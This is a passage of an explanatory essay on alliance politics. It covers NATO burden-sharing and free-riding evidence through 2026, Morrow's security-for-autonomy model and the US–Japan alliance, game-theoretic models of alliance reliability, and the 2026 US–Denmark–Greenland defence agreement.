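Olson and Zeckhauser found that allies with larger economies spent a larger share of them on defence. In *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), Sandler and John Forbes followed this correlation from 1960 to 1975 and found that it weakened after the mid-1960s. They linked this to "flexible response", a strategy NATO formally adopted in 1967, under which it would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces before resorting to nuclear weapons. Each ally then had more reason to pay for troops on its own territory, as the joint-product model predicts.

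American defence spending also fell at about the same time, from about 9% of GDP during the Vietnam War to about 5% by the late 1970s, which reduced the largest member's apparent burden for reasons unrelated to NATO's strategy. John Oneal, in *The Theory of Collective Action and Burden Sharing in NATO* (1990), also found that the size effect had declined since the alliance's early decades. He attributed this partly to the private aims of Greece, Turkey and Portugal, and partly to closer cooperation among the other European allies. Unlike Sandler's explanation, the second of these involves governments cooperating more rather than receiving different benefits.

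In *On Sharing NATO Defence Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (2000), Sandler and James Murdoch made similar comparisons across NATO members and found no evidence of disproportionate burdens in the 1990s. They warned that the problem might return as members bought weapons that benefited the whole alliance. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* (2014), Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu reported that larger, richer allies were again carrying a disproportionate burden in the later part of that period. This fits the warning, but in 2004 NATO had also admitted seven countries with much smaller economies than its leading members. If new members with small economies spend little, the correlation between economic size and defence burden rises even if no existing member changes its behaviour.

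These tests share serious weaknesses. With fourteen countries, a rank correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test. Olson and Zeckhauser's 0.49 only just passed, so a small drop in the correlation could make it non-significant without telling us much about whether the effect had disappeared.

Sandler and his co-authors also compared each ally's share of spending with its share of benefits, which they estimated from its national product, population and exposed borders. This comparison is closer to the theory, but nobody knows how much weight to give each component. Depending on the weights, a thinly populated country with a long border can look like either a free-rider or a generous contributor.

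Neumayer and Plumper studied how allies' military spending responded to changes in American and Soviet spending, and found that the smallest allies free-ride no more than other small ones. In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021), Joshua Alley studied about two hundred alliances between 1919 and 2007. He found little evidence that members with more economic weight in an alliance generally increase their military spending by more. This is probably the most damaging result for the size effect as a general law, since nearly all the favourable evidence comes from NATO, which is unusually unequal.

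None of this disproves free-riding itself, because ranking countries by the share of GDP they spend can't show what each would have spent without its allies' help.

### NATO spending in 2025 and 2026

At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members agreed to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, and up to another 1.5% on related needs such as protecting infrastructure and networks. They must submit annual plans, and NATO will review the targets in 2029 (NATO, 2026). By the Ankara summit a year later, the defence spending gap between the United States and its allies had narrowed considerably.

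*Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research institute ICDS, uses NATO's July 2026 estimates, which put American spending that year at $850 billion and spending by Canada and the European members at $634 billion. The American share is about 57%, down from 59% in 2025 and 70% in 2021. The gap has shrunk even more as a percentage of GDP. In 2014 the United States spent 3.71%, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026), while the other members together spent 1.4%. The 2026 estimates are 3.17% and 2.53%.

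The figures below combine the 2026 estimates from *New estimates* (2026) with the growth rates from The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты, а страны Балтии обогнали США*.

| Country | Core defence, % of GDP, 2026 | Real growth in spending since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 | 777% |
| Estonia | 5.10 | 232% |
| Latvia | 4.92 | 536% |
| Poland | 4.68 | 284% |
| Greece | 3.65 | 95% |
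| United States | 3.17 | 14% |
| Norway | 3.17 | 157% |
| Germany | 2.69 | 155% |
| Finland | 2.65 | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 | 42% |
| France | 2.22 | 39% |
| Italy | 2.10 | 108% |
| Spain | 2.00 | 183% |

Across the 31 members that have armed forces, the rank correlation between GDP and the share of it spent on defence is only about 0.08, so size is almost no guide to effort. Without Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the correlation rises to about 0.36, which would pass the one-tailed test that Olson and Zeckhauser used. Leaving out the three countries that fit the theory worst is not a fair test of it, but the result suggests that larger economies still tend to spend a greater share in much of the alliance, and that something else dominates in the Baltic.

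The free-riding prediction may fail in NATO because some members face a greater threat than others. The six European members that border Russia spend an average of 4.3% of GDP on defence, while the other 24, excluding the United States, average about 2.4%. Lithuania had the same neighbours in 2014, when it spent less than 1%, so geography alone can't explain the increase. Russia's behaviour also changed, and the countries closest to it had the most to fear.

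Allies' defense spending doesn't exactly track their proximity to Russia. Finland has the longest Russian border of any NATO member but spends a smaller share of GDP than Denmark, which has none. Finland relies on conscription and a large reserve, so its budget probably understates its effort. Greece has no border with Russia but is one of only five allies that spend above 3.5% of GDP. Its long rivalry with Turkey, a fellow NATO member, is a much better explanation, and defense against Turkey is the kind of private benefit that Sandler's model allows for.

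If defence is a pure public good, the original theory can't explain Lithuania's spending by saying that Lithuania values defence unusually highly. The American defence budget is several times Lithuania's entire GDP. If American forces protected Lithuania as well as its own would, it would already have more defence than it could afford to buy, however highly it valued defence. Its spending makes sense only if its own forces do something that American ones don't, such as being there on the first day of an invasion. Lithuania may also doubt that the Americans would come, and spending figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

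Lower American spending doesn't explain the European increase either. According to The Insider, American spending rose by about 9% in real terms between 2022 and 2026, while European and Canadian spending rose by about 70%. But the allies may expect the United States to spend less of its budget on defending them, which NATO's totals would not show. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) describes the allies as filling gaps left by a declining American role.

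American pressure has been intense. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) reports that President Trump complained about burden-sharing and about allies' contributions to US and Israeli action against Iran. Pressure probably explains the lowest spenders better than the highest. Poland passed 3.5% in 2024, before the Hague target existed, and the Baltic states now spend far more than that target requires. ICDS counts ten allies only slightly above 2% in 2026. Such clustering is more likely if governments are trying to meet a target at the lowest cost than if they are responding mainly to their own assessment of the threat.

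The 2025 figures show the same pattern. DW noted that ten allies had reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP, which put the whole alliance at or above the old 2% target. When NATO replaced planned with actual spending in July 2026, three of the ten had missed the target, with Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%.

The effect of the Hague pledge is harder to assess. At Ankara, NATO's leaders noted that European and Canadian spending had risen by more than $139 billion since they made the pledge. But NATO's account of the targets gives nearly the same figure for the increase between 2024 and 2025, and governments had set many of their 2025 budgets before they met in The Hague that June. At 2021 prices, the increase was just over $90 billion.

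US pressure and the Russian threat are also hard to separate in the frontline states, which have the most to lose from displeasing Washington. Spain, at the other end of the continent, has less to fear from Russia. It spends 2.00% of GDP on defence, and in 2026 it repeated its opposition to the 5% target.

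## Protection in exchange for deference

Big Atlantis would buy the same 400 units of defence with or without a treaty, so shared defence alone gives it little reason to sign one. Yet strong states have signed many treaties that commit them to defend weak ones. In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow proposed that strong states do this because the weak ally gives up some of its freedom to make its own policy in return.

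### What each side gives

Morrow treats security as a state's ability to preserve the parts of the status quo it likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. He calls an alliance asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy, as Miyaoka explains in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*. In a symmetric alliance, both sides gain the same thing. When France and Russia allied in the 1890s, for example, each wanted the other's army in case of war with Germany.

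This definition depends on what the members get, but Morrow also expects the members of an asymmetric alliance to be unequal in strength, because a state needs large armed forces to offer much protection. In return, the weaker ally can host bases from which its protector can send forces farther away, or let its protector influence its policies. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, three Pacific states without armies, have agreements under which the United States defends them and can keep other countries' forces out. They often vote with the United States at the United Nations, though the agreements don't require it.

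Iceland has no army, but it was a founding member of NATO, and from 1951 to 2006 it hosted American forces at Keflavik, where they could watch Soviet submarines and aircraft entering the North Atlantic. Morrow argued against the view that allies simply add up their forces against a common enemy, which would imply that Iceland was worthless to NATO. Turney (2017), in *Putting Power on Paper*, also finds this view too narrow for unequal partners, who may have quite different motives for building joint institutions.

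*Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that strong states ally with weaker ones partly to protect their own trade from other states or from civil conflict. The stronger state would then benefit even if its ally conceded nothing, so an alliance between unequal states doesn't by itself prove that the weaker one has given up any autonomy.

A strong state can trade protection for deference only if it can withhold the protection. Suppose Big Atlantis wants a base that would be worth 120 to Big and -50 to Little, because of lost freedom and local anger. If Big can leave Little undefended, Little should accept the base, since it values Big's protection at 300. But if Big's forces protect Little either way, Little can refuse the base without losing that protection.

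Defense spending figures don't count deference or the hosting of foreign bases. A country that hosts bases may be giving a good deal in return for its protection, even if it looks like a free-rider because it spends only 1% of GDP on its own forces.

### Why the bargain might last

Morrow expects asymmetric alliances to last longer than symmetric ones, partly because a change in the weaker ally's strength hardly affects the trade. Whether the weaker ally's army grows or shrinks, its bases are just as useful to its protector, and most of its security still comes from the protector's forces.

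Suppose a state needs 80 units of military force to deter its enemy. A weak state with 10 units relies on an ally with 90. If the weak state doubles its forces to 20, it is still 60 short and needs its ally almost as much as before. But if two allies with 50 units each face the same enemy and one doubles its forces to 100, that state can deter the enemy alone, and it will either want better terms or have little reason to stay.

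The example also shows the argument's limits. A weak state that increased its forces from 10 units to 80 would no longer need its protector. If the stronger ally's forces fell from 90 units to 60, the two allies together would have only 70, too few to deter the enemy. An unequal alliance is therefore robust to moderate changes only in the weaker ally's strength.

A change in capability may alter an alliance's terms without breaking it. Morrow predicts that a state will demand more autonomy from its partner when its own forces grow or its partner's decline.

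### Evidence from two centuries of alliances

Morrow tested his argument on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, and found that asymmetric alliances did last longer. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997), by the political scientist D. Scott Bennett, compares four explanations using 207 alliances.

Bennett used a hazard model, which estimates how features of an alliance raise or lower its risk of ending in a given period, if it has survived until then. If one type of alliance has a 10% chance of ending each year and another has a 5% chance, about 35% of the first type and 60% of the second will survive ten years. The model allows an alliance's features to change during its life. It can also include alliances that were still in force when the data ended, among them many of the longest-lasting cases.

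| Explanation | What should affect how long an alliance lasts | Bennett's result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up forces | Threats and changes in military strength | One prediction received some support, but another result went in the opposite direction |
| Security for autonomy | The trade between larger and smaller members | Key elements supported |
| Domestic politics | The type of regime and changes of regime | Key elements supported |
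| Institutionalisation | Time for joint institutions to develop | Not supported, because older alliances were more likely to end |

Bennett's last result, that alliances become more likely to end as they age, is surprising. Fragile alliances tend to end early, so the alliances that remain should be sturdier on average, and the risk of ending should appear to fall with age even if institutions have no effect.

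Bennett's support for Morrow is less complete than the table suggests. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, report that Bennett's analysis did not support the claim that asymmetric alliances last longer. This is compatible with Bennett's summary, which reports support only for "key elements" of the security-autonomy explanation. His study is therefore better evidence that allies trade security for autonomy than that inequality makes alliances last. Leeds and Savun also note that he found no significant link between regime change and the end of an alliance, so his support for the domestic explanation is partial too.

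Morrow and Bennett both looked at changes within five-year periods. Leeds and Savun object that leaders should care about how much has changed since they signed the treaty. If a junior partner gains 15% on its ally every five years, no single period shows a dramatic change, but after twenty years it has gained about 75%. Leeds and Savun compared conditions with those at the time of signing and found that changes in members' power made an alliance more likely to end early. But their hypothesis covers a change in either member's power, so this finding doesn't refute Morrow's claim about the weaker member.

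They also recorded what happened to 304 phases of two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 cases a member violated the terms or withdrew early, and in 75 the members negotiated new obligations. Another 47 ran to their agreed end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence to an outside power. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new alliance with the same main obligations.

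The alliances that ran to their agreed end had the shortest average duration, so duration is a poor measure of success. In April 1866 Italy and Prussia signed an alliance against Austria that would lapse if Prussia did not go to war within three months. War began in June, and by October Italy had acquired Venetia, the territory it wanted. This alliance would rank near the bottom in a study that measured success by duration.

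### Japan's growing contribution

Japan's alliance with the United States began as something close to Morrow's trade. Japan's constitution renounces war, and its early postwar governments kept the armed forces small and concentrated on economic growth. Under the 1960 security treaty, both countries must act against an attack on either one in territory that Japan administers, so Japan has no treaty duty to defend Hawaii. In return for American protection, Japan lets the United States use bases there to defend the country and to maintain peace in the Far East.

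The treaty also commits both countries to develop their ability to resist attack. A 1948 US Senate resolution called for military partnerships built on "self-help and mutual aid", so the United States wanted more from its allies than bases. Miyaoka therefore divides the alliance into two layers. In the symmetric layer, both countries supply defence and logistics. In the asymmetric layer, Japan supplies bases, and the United States supplies nuclear deterrence and the ability to strike an enemy's territory. He considers Morrow's definition too narrow for American alliances after the Second World War, because under that definition the weaker side supplies only autonomy.

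The symmetric layer of the US-Japan alliance has grown a great deal. Japan's military spending rose in every decade from the 1960s except the 2000s. The two governments' 1978 guidelines concentrated on an attack on Japan itself. The 1997 guidelines added crises in the surrounding area, and a 1999 law allowed Japanese forces to provide logistical support and search and rescue during such crises. In the 2000s Japan sent forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq for support and reconstruction. In 2014 the cabinet partly accepted a right to use force in defence of another country, and the 2015 guidelines covered attacks on countries other than Japan.

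In December 2022 Japan decided to raise defence spending to 2% of GDP by the 2027 fiscal year and to acquire missiles that can strike enemy bases. In October 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi brought the spending target forward by two years. The new missiles make Japan less reliant on the United States for strikes on enemy territory, but it remains just as reliant on the United States for nuclear deterrence.

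If junior partners reclaim autonomy as they grow stronger, the American presence in Japan should have shrunk as Japan rearmed. The area of the American bases fell sharply in the 1950s but changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. It fell modestly in 2016, when the United States returned much of a training area in Okinawa. In 1978 Japan began to share the cost of stationing American troops. Those payments peaked in 1999, but spending on relocating American forces has risen since 2007.

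Miyaoka suggests three reasons why Japan's concessions have persisted. The alliance has taken on more missions, and the United States fears that it could not easily recover a base it gave up. The bases also make the American promise to defend Japan more believable, because an enemy that attacked Japan would probably have to fight the American troops there.

The last reason is probably the most important for Morrow's theory. He treats a base as something the weaker ally gives up in return for security, but here the base provides security to both sides. Japan therefore has less reason to remove it as its own forces grow, especially while the threats it faces are also growing. The burden is uneven within Japan, because most of the benefit is national while people living near the bases put up with the noise and accidents.

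The area that US bases occupy is a crude measure of Japan's deference. Under notes exchanged in 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before launching certain combat operations from those bases. If Japan gained a greater say in those decisions, the terms of the alliance would change substantially even if no base closed.

The case counts against Morrow's description of what the weaker ally supplies, but it supports his prediction about duration. Japan became much stronger and the alliance survived.

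South Korea has tried harder to reclaim what it conceded. It recovered peacetime control of its armed forces from the American-led command in 1994 and has sought wartime control since the 2000s. A junior ally can also get its way while remaining weaker than its protector. *Asymmetry of Power and Attention in Alliance Relations* (2016), which examines the alliance between South Korea and the United States, argues that the weaker side has more at stake and so pays more attention to the alliance, which can give it leverage. During fishing disputes in the 1970s with Britain, a much stronger ally, Iceland threatened to close the base at Keflavik, and in 1976 Britain accepted most of Iceland's demands.

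### Allies who doubt their protector

Pakistan left the South-East Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a US-led alliance, after its 1971 war with India. Its allies had not fought for it, and it lost East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh. The United States had promised help only against communist aggression, so it had not broken its promise, but Pakistan had learned that membership would not protect it from India, the enemy it feared most.

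A weak ally may therefore leave because it no longer expects protection, even if it needs it as much as ever. This is consistent with Morrow's explanation, since a state that expects little security has no reason to keep deferring. But the forecast then depends on the weaker ally's beliefs, and relative strength is a poor guide to those. In the earlier example, an ally with 90 units of force is worth nothing to a state that expects it not to fight.

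Leaving is only one way a junior ally can respond. In *Exploitative friendships*, Fukushima distinguishes four strategies, based on how much the ally depends on its protector and how willing it is to coordinate with that protector.

| | Reluctant to coordinate | Eager to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| More dependent | Cheap-riding | Rescue-compelling |
| Less dependent | Autonomy-seeking | Favour-currying |

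Fukushima argues that a junior ally's choice of strategy depends on how committed the protector seems, how the local balance of power is changing, and whether the ally wants to change that balance by force. Rescue-compelling is the most dangerous strategy for the protector, and it can make a crisis more likely to escalate. A junior ally may choose this strategy if it doubts its protector's commitment while its enemy is growing stronger.

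This typology also qualifies Morrow's argument, because a junior ally partly chooses how dependent it is. Two states of the same size under the same protector can behave quite differently if one builds up its own forces and the other doesn't, so we can't predict from strength alone how much deference a protector will receive.

### Staying because leaving costs too much

On 1 November 1956, Prime Minister Imre Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the alliance the Soviet Union had formed with seven Eastern European states the year before. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. Soviet leaders had already decided to intervene, so the announcement didn't cause the attack, but no later Hungarian government could assume it was free to leave. Hungary stayed in the Pact until the alliance dissolved in 1991.

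Judged by duration alone, the Warsaw Pact did very well. It lasted 36 years, while the alliances that ended in the period Leeds and Savun studied lasted 9.3 years on average, though all of those had only two members.

Suppose a government values membership at 10 and independence at 30, but expects an invasion to cost it 50. If the government is certain that leaving would bring an invasion, leaving is worth −20 and it stays. It will leave once it thinks the chance of invasion is below 40%, even if the alliance's benefits haven't changed. An alliance held together by the threat of invasion can therefore look stable for decades and then collapse quickly.

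Albania's exit from the Warsaw Pact shows how much the credibility of a threat to invade matters. Albania stopped taking part in 1961 and formally withdrew in 1968, after the Soviet Union and several allies had invaded Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union did not invade Albania. Albania bordered no other member, so it would have been much harder to reach than Hungary, and it had found another patron in China.

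In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall without sending in troops, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved within two years. This fits the explanation that coercion held the Pact together, but the governments that wanted to leave had replaced the ones that joined. Many of the old rulers had relied on Soviet power to protect them from their own citizens, so for them the Pact may have been a genuine exchange of autonomy for security, even though much of the population would have rejected it.

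Eastern Europeans did not object to unequal alliances as such, since they left one alliance dominated by a superpower and chose to join another. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and the territory of all seven of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact partners is now in NATO.

An alliance can also last because its members have no good alternative, even if nobody is threatening them. Leeds and Savun note that leaders may keep an alliance they wouldn't form again, because breaking or renegotiating it would be worse than keeping it. Japan could not replace American nuclear deterrence without building its own weapons or finding another nuclear protector, and both would be very difficult. The length of the alliance therefore doesn't prove that Japan is satisfied with its terms. But Japan's position differs from Hungary's in an important way, because the United States did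 not create this lack of alternatives by threatening to invade if Japan left.

How a protector responds to an ally's refusal is better evidence of the ally's consent than how long the alliance has lasted. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, and they did. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a new treaty for American bases. The United States withdrew its forces the following year, but the two countries' mutual defence treaty remained in force. In 2014, as China pressed its claims in the South China Sea, the Philippines signed an agreement giving American forces access to its bases again.

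## When the stronger party's promise is not believed

When the Philippines gave American forces access to its bases again in 2014, it still didn't know whether the United States would defend Philippine ships in the South China Sea. The two countries' 1951 treaty covers attacks on Philippine forces "in the Pacific", and American leaders did not state plainly until 2019 that this included the South China Sea. A clearer promise would have reassured the Philippines and perhaps deterred China. It might also have encouraged Philippine leaders to take risks that American sailors would have had to share.

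### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes this as a choice all allies face. An ally may fear that its partner won't help when needed (abandonment), or that its partner will draw it into a conflict over something it doesn't care about (entrapment). Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A firm promise gives a partner less reason to look for another protector but makes it bolder. A vague promise keeps the partner cautious, but it may then arm itself or make peace with the enemy.

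Snyder illustrates the dilemma with the decade before the First World War. In July 1914 Germany promised to support its only dependable great-power ally, Austria-Hungary, in whatever it did about Serbia. Refusing might have ended the alliance, but the promise helped bring about a European war. Historians still dispute whether Germany mainly feared losing its ally or wanted the war for its own reasons.

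A state's fear of abandonment depends largely on how much it needs the alliance. In the Atlantis example, Little nets 400 under Big's protection and 100 alone, so we can put its dependence at 300. Big nets 400 either way, so its dependence is zero. If another protector offered Little 350, Little's dependence would fall to 50, even though neither country's strength had changed.

In an alliance of equals, each side usually fears both abandonment and entrapment. Before 1914, for example, neither France nor Russia could safely disappoint the other. In a very unequal alliance, the weaker member mostly fears abandonment, while the stronger one mostly fears entrapment. The stronger member can manage without the alliance, so cases differ mainly in how much the weaker member depends on it. A very dependent ally may join wars it would otherwise avoid. South Korea sent more than 300,000 troops to Vietnam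 over the course of the war, partly to keep American forces in Korea.

A strong state can depend on a weak one if it needs to keep the weak state's territory out of an enemy's hands. The United States would have lost a great deal if the Soviet Union had gained West German industry, even though it didn't need West German soldiers to guard its own coast. This made the American promise to defend West Germany more believable, but it also made it harder for the United States to use the threat of withdrawing that promise. Snyder considered the dilemma milder in the Cold War than before 1914, because two superpowers dominated the system and their allies had few other states to turn to.

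If a protector is conciliatory towards the enemy, its allies may suspect that it will make a deal at their expense, but if it is confrontational, they may fear a war on their territory.

### When breaking a promise pays

Allies find a promise easier to believe if keeping it is in the promiser's interest. Game theorists study this by supposing that two members face the same choice in every period. They can keep their agreement or break it, and if one breaks it, the other never cooperates again. Four terms describe a member's position:

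- C is what it gets in each period while both keep the agreement.
- D is what it gets in the one period when it breaks the agreement and the other still keeps it.
- P is what it gets in each period after cooperation has ended, so P is its outside option.
- δ (delta) is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1−δ). Breaking it is worth D now and P in every later period, or D + δP/(1−δ). The member keeps its promise if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1−δ gives C ≥ (1−δ)D + δP, which rearranges to

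δ ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

| | Weaker member | Stronger member |
|---|---|---|
| C, both keep the agreement | 10 | 10 |
| D, breaking it while the other keeps it | 14 | 14 |
| P, after cooperation ends | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest δ at which it keeps its promise | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Both members gain 4 by breaking the agreement. The weaker member then loses 8 in every later period, while the stronger one loses only 2. The stronger member must therefore care twice as much about the future to keep the agreement. This is consistent with Jervis (1978), who argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they have little to gain from exploiting each other and a lot to lose if neither cooperates.

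The weight δ also depends on how likely the relationship is to last. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year but thinks there is a 60% chance that the agreement will still matter by then, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With the numbers above, the weaker member would keep its promise and the stronger one would break it. A leader who expects to leave office soon may give the future even less weight.

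A strong member may also gain more from cooperation, so strength doesn't always make its promise less reliable. If it gets 12 from the agreement instead of 10, its threshold falls to 2/6, or 0.33, the same as the weaker member's.

The formula also assumes that the wronged member will refuse to cooperate again, which is hard to believe when that member is weak. In each period without cooperation, the weaker member loses 8 and the stronger one only 2. If δ is 0.9, the stronger member loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 over two periods of punishment, which is less than the 4 it gained. The weaker member would have to hold out for at least three periods to outweigh that gain, and the stronger one may reasonably expect it to give in sooner.

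Other allies can make the punishment more effective. If two more allies in the same position would also stop cooperating, the strong member would lose 6 per period instead of 2, and its threshold would fall to 0.40. Douglas Gibler found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances, according to a summary of his research in *Previous commitments & future promises*. But other allies may not object to every broken promise. In a study of US alliances in Asia, Henry argues that allies care more about their own risks of abandonment and entrapment than about loyalty for its own sake. An ally that fears entrapment may be relieved when its protector refuses to fight for someone else.

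### When power is about to shift

In the repeated game, members' strength stays the same. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed why a bargain can fail when members expect their strength to change. The member gaining strength will later be able to demand better terms, and it can't credibly promise not to.

Suppose two members divide a total value of 1 in each period and give each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. One member is about to lose strength and must decide whether to stay in the agreement or break it now. If it breaks the agreement, it will lose 0.5 once and win half of the value from then on.

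1. Breaking now is worth half of 10, minus 0.5, which is 4.5. The declining member will stay only if staying is worth at least that much.
2. The most the other member can offer in the current period is everything, which is 1.
3. From the next period, the other member needs to offer only as much as the declining one could then win by breaking. If the declining member could win 45% of the value, that is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. If it could win only 20%, it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
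4. Seen from the current period, these future amounts are worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.
5. Staying is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 if the declining member's share falls to 45%, and 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 if it falls to 20%.

The declining member accepts the fall to 45%, because accepting is worth 4.6 to it and rejecting is worth 4.5. It rejects the fall to 20%, even if the other member offers it everything now, and the lowest level it would accept is about 44%.

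Breaking the agreement is wasteful because an equal split forever would be worth 5 to each member, while a break leaves each with 4.5 if both lose 0.5 in it. But after the declining member falls to 20%, the rising member could get 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 by breaking the agreement, so it would abandon an equal split that gave it only 5. To keep the declining member in the agreement, the rising member would have to give it everything now and promise it about 0.39 in every future period. Keeping that promise would leave the rising member with about 6.1, which is less than 7.5, so the declining member has no reason to believe it.

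The agreement can survive a gradual decline that would have destroyed it if it had happened all at once. Suppose the declining member falls from 50% to 20% in six steps of five percentage points, one per period. Breaking the agreement now is still worth 4.5, and the future is worth 3.6 after the first step, so the other member needs to offer only 0.9 now and even less at each later step.

A weak state may also cause a shift in power itself by giving up its source of leverage. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and Ukraine couldn't take the weapons back. Ukraine had given up less leverage than the size of the arsenal suggests, however, because it had never controlled the launch codes and might have struggled to keep the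 weapons usable.

### Which promises states have broken

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examines which alliance commitments states are likely to break, using commitments that wars triggered between 1816 and 1944. States again fulfilled about three-quarters of them. They were more likely to break a commitment if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers broke their commitments more often than minor powers did, and democracies broke theirs less often than other states.

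The finding about major powers fits the repeated game, in which a member with a good outside option needs a stronger reason to stay honest, but it doesn't show that outside options are the cause. Major powers may also be asked to do more, while a small ally can often fulfil its promise by opening a port or lending a few soldiers.

Leeds and Savun found that 34% of their cases ended in violation, while Leeds's wartime study found that states broke a quarter of their commitments. The two figures are not comparable because Leeds and Savun also counted peacetime violations, such as withdrawing from an alliance before its scheduled end.

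Leeds and Savun linked changes in a member's power to alliances ending early. They expected this whether the member had become stronger or weaker, because a stronger ally needs less help, while a weaker one is less useful to its partner and risks more by joining a war. A change in a member's political system, a decline in the outside threat and a new alliance with another state also made an early end more likely. The effect of new alliances fits the idea that better alternatives reduce dependence.

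We can't tell from these results whether strong states break more promises than weak ones. Leeds and Savun analysed alliances as a whole, because each side tends to blame the other when an alliance fails and it is very hard to establish who is responsible.

They also gave a reason to expect fewer violations in unequal alliances. If a protector receives bases or political support in return for security, it loses those as well when it breaks its promise. In the repeated game, this lowers P. A major power may therefore be less reliable in general than a minor one, but quite reliable towards an ally that supplies something it needs.

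### Pressing allies to pay

A protector can try to use its ally's fear of abandonment to make the ally pay more for defense. Brian Blankenship's *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), a study of American alliances formed during the Cold War, examines why the United States pressed some allies hard and barely pressed others. Blankenship argues that a protector wants to save money but also to keep its influence. An ally that pays for strong forces of its own is cheaper to defend, but it can more easily refuse its protector's requests.

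In Blankenship's account, three conditions affect whether a protector presses its allies to contribute more. Allies with large economies and populations could contribute the most, but they could also become independent most easily. A serious shared threat makes it safer to press them, because they still need protection after they rearm. A protector whose resources are stretched has more reason to accept a loss of influence.

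Blankenship argues that pressure works best when the protector combines threats of abandonment with assurances of protection. To see why, suppose certain protection is worth 300 to Little. The most Little would pay is 300 multiplied by the amount that paying raises its chance of receiving help.

| Big's policy | Chance of help if Little pays | Chance of help if it doesn't | Most Little would pay |
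|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Threat with a firm assurance | 100% | 40% | 180 |
| Threat that casts doubt on everything | 60% | 40% | 60 |

If Big promises to defend Little unconditionally, Little has no reason to pay. A threat to withhold protection works only if Little believes that paying will secure it. If Big's threats convince Little that Big might not come even if Little pays, Little is likely to spend its money on its own forces. Its military budget may then rise sharply, and Big may conclude that the pressure has worked, even though Little trusts Big less than before.

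South Korea responded in this way in the 1970s. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971 as part of a policy of having Asian allies do more for their own defence. The South Korean government began a large programme to modernise its forces, as Washington wanted, but it also started a secret nuclear weapons programme, which Washington later pressed it to abandon.

Doubt can also make people less willing to rely on shared arrangements. For a doctoral dissertation on alliance commitments, Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens and found that an unreliable partner reduced their trust in the agreement and made them want less military integration. Governments don't always follow public opinion, but allied forces rely heavily on such integration to fight together.

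### Greenland

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. It leaves each member to take the action it "deems necessary", so the promise has always depended on what the strongest member would choose to do.

In March 2025 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not defend allies that didn't pay. An ally could respond to this conditional threat by paying. In June, on his way to the NATO summit in The Hague, he said there were numerous definitions of Article 5, which cast doubt on the protection of every ally, including those that paid. The following day he and the other leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad" commitment to collective defence, and at the same summit allies made their new spending pledge.

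The dispute over Greenland raised the fear that a protector might take an ally's territory, which is distinct from the fears of abandonment and entrapment. Trump had wanted to acquire the island since at least 2019, and in his second term he threatened to seize it from Denmark, according to Global News' *Trump signs Arctic security deal with Greenland, Denmark* (2026). Denmark had been a loyal ally, and more than 40 of its soldiers had died in Afghanistan, one of the highest losses per head in the American-led coalition.

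The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September 2026. It allows the United States to expand its base at Pituffik and to establish defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. *U.S. Secures 'Permanent Control' of Greenland Security in New Arctic Deal* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the agreement has no expiry date and would still apply if Greenland became independent. States outside NATO may not station troops or make sensitive investments on the island without written approval from all three parties.

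Trump said that the deal gave the United States permanent control over Greenland's security. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* is more limited. It reaffirms Danish sovereignty and requires the parties to agree on the details of the two new sites. The United States "may establish" further sites, but the parties must agree on how to implement them. If they can't agree within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. A Danish government could read these terms as a veto over further sites, and an American one as a right to them with only the details left to settle.

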